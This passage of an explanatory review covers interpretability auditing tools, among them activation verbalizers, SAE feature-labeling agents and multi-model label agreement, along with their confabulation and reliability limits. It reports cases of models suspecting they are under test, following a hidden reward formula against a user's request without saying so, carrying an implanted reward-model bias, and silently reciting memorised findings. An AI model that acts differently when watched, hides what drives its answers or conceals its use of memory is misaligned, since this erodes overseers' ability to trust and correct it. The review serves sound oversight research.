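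In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read the descriptions of the model's activations, where the behaviour was described as a known reward-model bias. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the reason they shared. The SAE's training text did not include the invented documents, but the verbalizer could describe the idea because it had started as a copy of a model trained on them. This is the best evidence so far that a labeler can benefit from sharing the model's knowledge.

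The agent still failed in about six runs out of seven, and its success depended partly on what the researchers already knew. They trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor new to the model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The autoencoder added nothing when the agent could search only the pretraining documents, where searching alone worked well. It did raise the success rate when the agent could search all the training data, where the agent tended to look in the wrong part.

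### False details

The descriptions often include things that are not in the text, a problem researchers call confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions for Opus 4.6 into separate claims and compare each with the text Opus had been reading. The text supported about 64% of the claims about its theme, 28% of those that named a particular person or source, and 24% of those about details such as quotations. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

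This pattern is unfortunate for auditors in an unfamiliar field, who can often see the theme themselves but need the labeler for the details. In the zinc-finger example, "proteins" is the theme and "zinc finger" is the detail.

An auditor can check the descriptions in two ways without knowing the subject. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true. The model's own mistakes would probably pass both checks. If the model confused two enzymes while reading a paper, the wrong enzyme would keep appearing in the descriptions and would matter to the reconstruction. The descriptions would then be true of the model but false about the paper, and only someone who knew the enzymes would notice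 the model's error.

Comparing claims with the text can also be difficult for a non-expert. As an example of a false detail, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a description that says a passage about Korean historical records refers to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty. Another passage in the same paper cites the Annals under their English title. If the tested passage did too, the claim was correct, and the judge rejected it only because the name was in Korean. A historian of Korea would think to check this, but an auditor who searched the passage for the Korean title would find nothing.

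In another example, the verbalizer described a question from a multilingual exam as following "Hausa/Yoruba" conventions. The two languages are unrelated, and anyone who reads either one could tell whether the question was written in it. Someone who reads neither might think the description was precise, although in this case they could check the language with a language identification program.

### Claims about what the model is thinking

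A claim about the model's reasoning is harder to check, because there is no text to compare it with and nobody can observe the reasoning directly. For example, Anthropic reports that descriptions showed signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

The researchers therefore tested whether the measure changed when it should. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The share of transcripts with signs of suspicion fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the differences were within chance. The share rose when they added a direction associated with being tested to the activations, and fell when they subtracted it. These results support using the measure to compare conditions, but not treating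 the 26% figure as the rate at which the model suspects a test. In an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's written reasoning did, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

An auditor can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description $z$ to get an edited version $z'$, reconstructed both, and added the difference to the original activation:

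$$\mathbf{h} \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{R(z') - R(z)}{\|R(z') - R(z)\|}$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. After the edit, the model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random direction. Because the edit did not mention odd numbers, it must have done more than make a particular word more likely. This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model. An edit that changed the planned rhyme in a couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

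### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Researchers outside Anthropic have used the published training code to find out how much the descriptions depend on the warm start. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the summaries that Claude wrote. In one test, they ended every summary with a call to destroy Carthage. Training on reconstruction removed that sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping reproduce the activation.

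In another test, they asked Claude for summaries in which every statement was false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the accuracy of the trained verbalizers' claims:

| Summaries used for the warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Accuracy after warm start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

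The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although nearly everything it wrote was false. This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn to decode.

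These tests covered one small model and a fairly small set of documents, and even the ordinary version was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. But they show that an auditor can't treat a high FVE as a sign that the descriptions are true.

The compute required also limits the method. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. In May 2026, Anthropic considered the method impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and testing those hypotheses with other methods. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. According to the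 update, such tools are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### An agent and a single pass

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent using Claude Opus 4.1. Unlike a natural language autoencoder, it runs experiments. They gave it circuits from six published analyses by human researchers and asked it to work out what each component does. Most of the components were attention heads. In the best-known case, GPT-2 has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

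For each component, the agent could check which earlier tokens the component attended to and which next words its output favoured. It could also swap in the output the component produced on a different prompt and see how the model's prediction changed. The agent proposed several hypotheses, designed experiments to distinguish between them, and repeated this until it judged the results sufficient. It used an average of 14 tool calls per component. For comparison, the researchers gave the agent's language model a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in a single pass. GPT-5 then matched each explanation with one of the published descriptions.

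Both systems came fairly close to the published accounts, but the agent did no better than the single pass. One possible reason is that the score counted only the final answer and gave no direct credit for ruling out a wrong hypothesis. The published accounts were also an imperfect standard, and an agent that correctly doubted one would have lost points. For example, human researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

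Memorisation of published findings was another problem. When asked about the GPT-2 circuit, Claude listed the heads by number and described their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the findings. But Claude had not mentioned recognising the circuit during its analysis, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, so an auditor who read only its reports would have had little reason to suspect that it had memorised the answer.

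To see whether Claude was relying on memory, the researchers mixed noise into the experimental results:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{true result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy hardly changed with $\alpha$ up to about 0.7. Above that, it fell substantially for both systems, so memory alone cannot explain their success. The results up to 0.7 are ambiguous, because Claude might have been recalling the answer or might still have seen the pattern through the noise. In a field where the auditor can't judge the explanations, a noise test like this would at least show whether an agent's conclusions depend on its experiments.

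### Checking groups of components without an expert

Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The size of the change therefore serves as a distance between the heads. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

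$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

which approaches 1 when groups are tight and well separated, and is negative when heads are closer to another group than to their own. The table gives averages for the groups proposed by the human researchers, by each system and at random:

| Circuit | Human researchers | Agent | Single pass | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
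| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Colours of objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Contents of boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

Both systems did better than chance everywhere, but the human groups usually did better. For the colours of objects, even the human groups scored close to zero, so the published grouping may not be a good standard there. The test doesn't evaluate the descriptions, so a system could group the heads perfectly and score well even if it gave every group the wrong name.

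### Agents that test their own labels

Other agents use experiments to improve the labels of SAE features. One of the agents in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* starts with an ordinary label, writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and revises the label if the feature does not respond as predicted. One feature's initial label was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", and the revised label described informal French in discussions of technology. Language models of this kind can understand French, so a lack of expertise in the language does not explain why the first label omitted it.

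The study reports that a revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each ranking included up to four revised labels and only one original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are therefore about what chance would produce, and GPT-4o mini's original labels did better than chance. The French example shows that revision can help, but the win rates don't show that it helps on average. Comparing only the final label with the original would be a fairer test.

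Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent whose feature labels are tested on both prompts that fit the label and near-misses, which almost fit. Let $A$ be the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature, and $B$ the share of near-misses that don't. The input score is the harmonic mean of $A$ and $B$, so a vague label with $A = 1$ and $B = 0.2$ scores only 0.33, while a simple average would give it 0.6. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, the agent scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent, SAGE.

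The agent generates the near-misses, which are hard negatives, itself, so it can find only the confusions that they test for. An agent that did not generate "coffin" would pass the coffee feature discussed earlier. A language model can easily generate near-misses in English, but for a DNA sequence or a protein family it might fail to generate the one that would expose the confusion.

The agent also amplifies each feature to see which words become more likely. Among 215 features with good descriptions of both their inputs and their effects, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%. For example, one feature fires on "tourism" and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Most labels in the earlier cases are based only on what makes a feature fire, so they can be correct without describing what the feature does to the output.

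### When several labelers agree

An auditor who can't judge a feature's label might ask several language models to label the feature and trust the labels on which they agree. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into an auditing tool. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each described 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. The tool groups similar phrases from the three descriptions and shows them beside the passages that activate the feature, along with detection scores and two related measures.

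Three interpretability researchers each used the tool for about two hours. They decided whether a feature had a good description and, if not, whether the labelers had missed a pattern or the feature had none. Each made between 138 and 168 judgements, which a simple classifier extended to the remaining features. Kim and colleagues compared this with applying fixed thresholds to the automated scores. Of the features with no coherent pattern, the thresholds classed 58% as well explained and only 10% as having no pattern. In the three researchers' sessions, that second figure was between 67% and 87%.

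The labels that the classifier filled in scored between 0.23 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, much lower than the 0.60 to 0.65 for labels that the researchers assigned by hand. The reference answers came from one of the paper's authors, who had consulted Claude's reasoning, so they are not an independent standard.

Showing people the labelers' agreed answer can also mislead them. One researcher read the agreed phrase "missing" before looking at the passages, searched for it, found few matches and rejected the label. The researcher later saw that the passages expressed the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed three judgements in this way. The other two researchers formed their own view of the passages first and didn't have this problem.

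The experts in this study knew how SAEs work and could read the passages. An auditor without expertise in protein sequences could not form an independent view first, and would have little evidence except the agreement.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Agreement between labelers is useful only if they tend to make different mistakes. They may not, since companies train their models on much of the same text and the models probably have gaps in the same rare subjects. Kim and colleagues warn that agreement may reflect shared biases. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often labelers make the same mistakes.

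Liu and colleagues provide some measurements. They had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat judgements that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had made about whether descriptions passed. The two models agreed on 87.1% of decisions about a feature's effect on the output and on 80.4% of decisions about how that effect relates to what makes the feature fire. But an agreement rate does not reveal how often both models are wrong. In these invented cases, two judges with equal error rates always agree about 80% of the time:

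| Error rate of each judge | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1% | 80% |
| 20% | 10% | 80% |
| 30% | 20% | 80% |

In the first case, the judges' errors are independent, and a decision on which they agree is almost always right. In the last, a quarter of the decisions on which they agree are wrong. To tell the cases apart, someone has to know the right answers. The useful quantity is the ratio

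$$r = \frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{P(\text{first wrong}) \times P(\text{second wrong})}$$

which is 1 when errors are independent. In the three rows it is about 1, 2.5 and 2.2. The highest possible value also depends on the error rate: two judges that are each wrong 20% of the time, always on the same items, would have a ratio of 5.

Human judgements can stand in for the right answers. Two interpretability researchers rated 40 of the descriptions that link a feature's inputs to its effects. One agreed with DeepSeek's pass decisions on 38 of them and the other on 37. This suggests that DeepSeek made few errors on that task, though the sample is small and the features came from a model of ordinary text. The comparison does not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol made the same errors.

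Haklay and colleagues' study illustrates a risk of relying on a second company's model as a judge. They used GPT-5 to judge Claude, but both models had learned the published account of the same circuit. That account was mostly sound, but if it had been wrong, GPT-5 might well have approved Claude's repetition of the mistake.

Different labelers can also make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to their knowledge. The labelers in Karne's Serbian tests were given no examples where a feature didn't fire, and the judge for the Boltz-1 features was instructed to consider amino-acid identity first. A model from another company would have received the same examples and instruction. Changing the examples or the prompt may therefore help more than changing the model.

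These studies do not show whether a labeler from another model family would catch the first one's mistakes in a specialised field. Protein features with a near-perfect match in Swiss-Prot would be a good test. Researchers could hide the database records, have models from several families label the features, and ask biochemists to grade the labels. If $r$ were close to 1, an auditor who knew no biochemistry would have good reason to use a second labeler.
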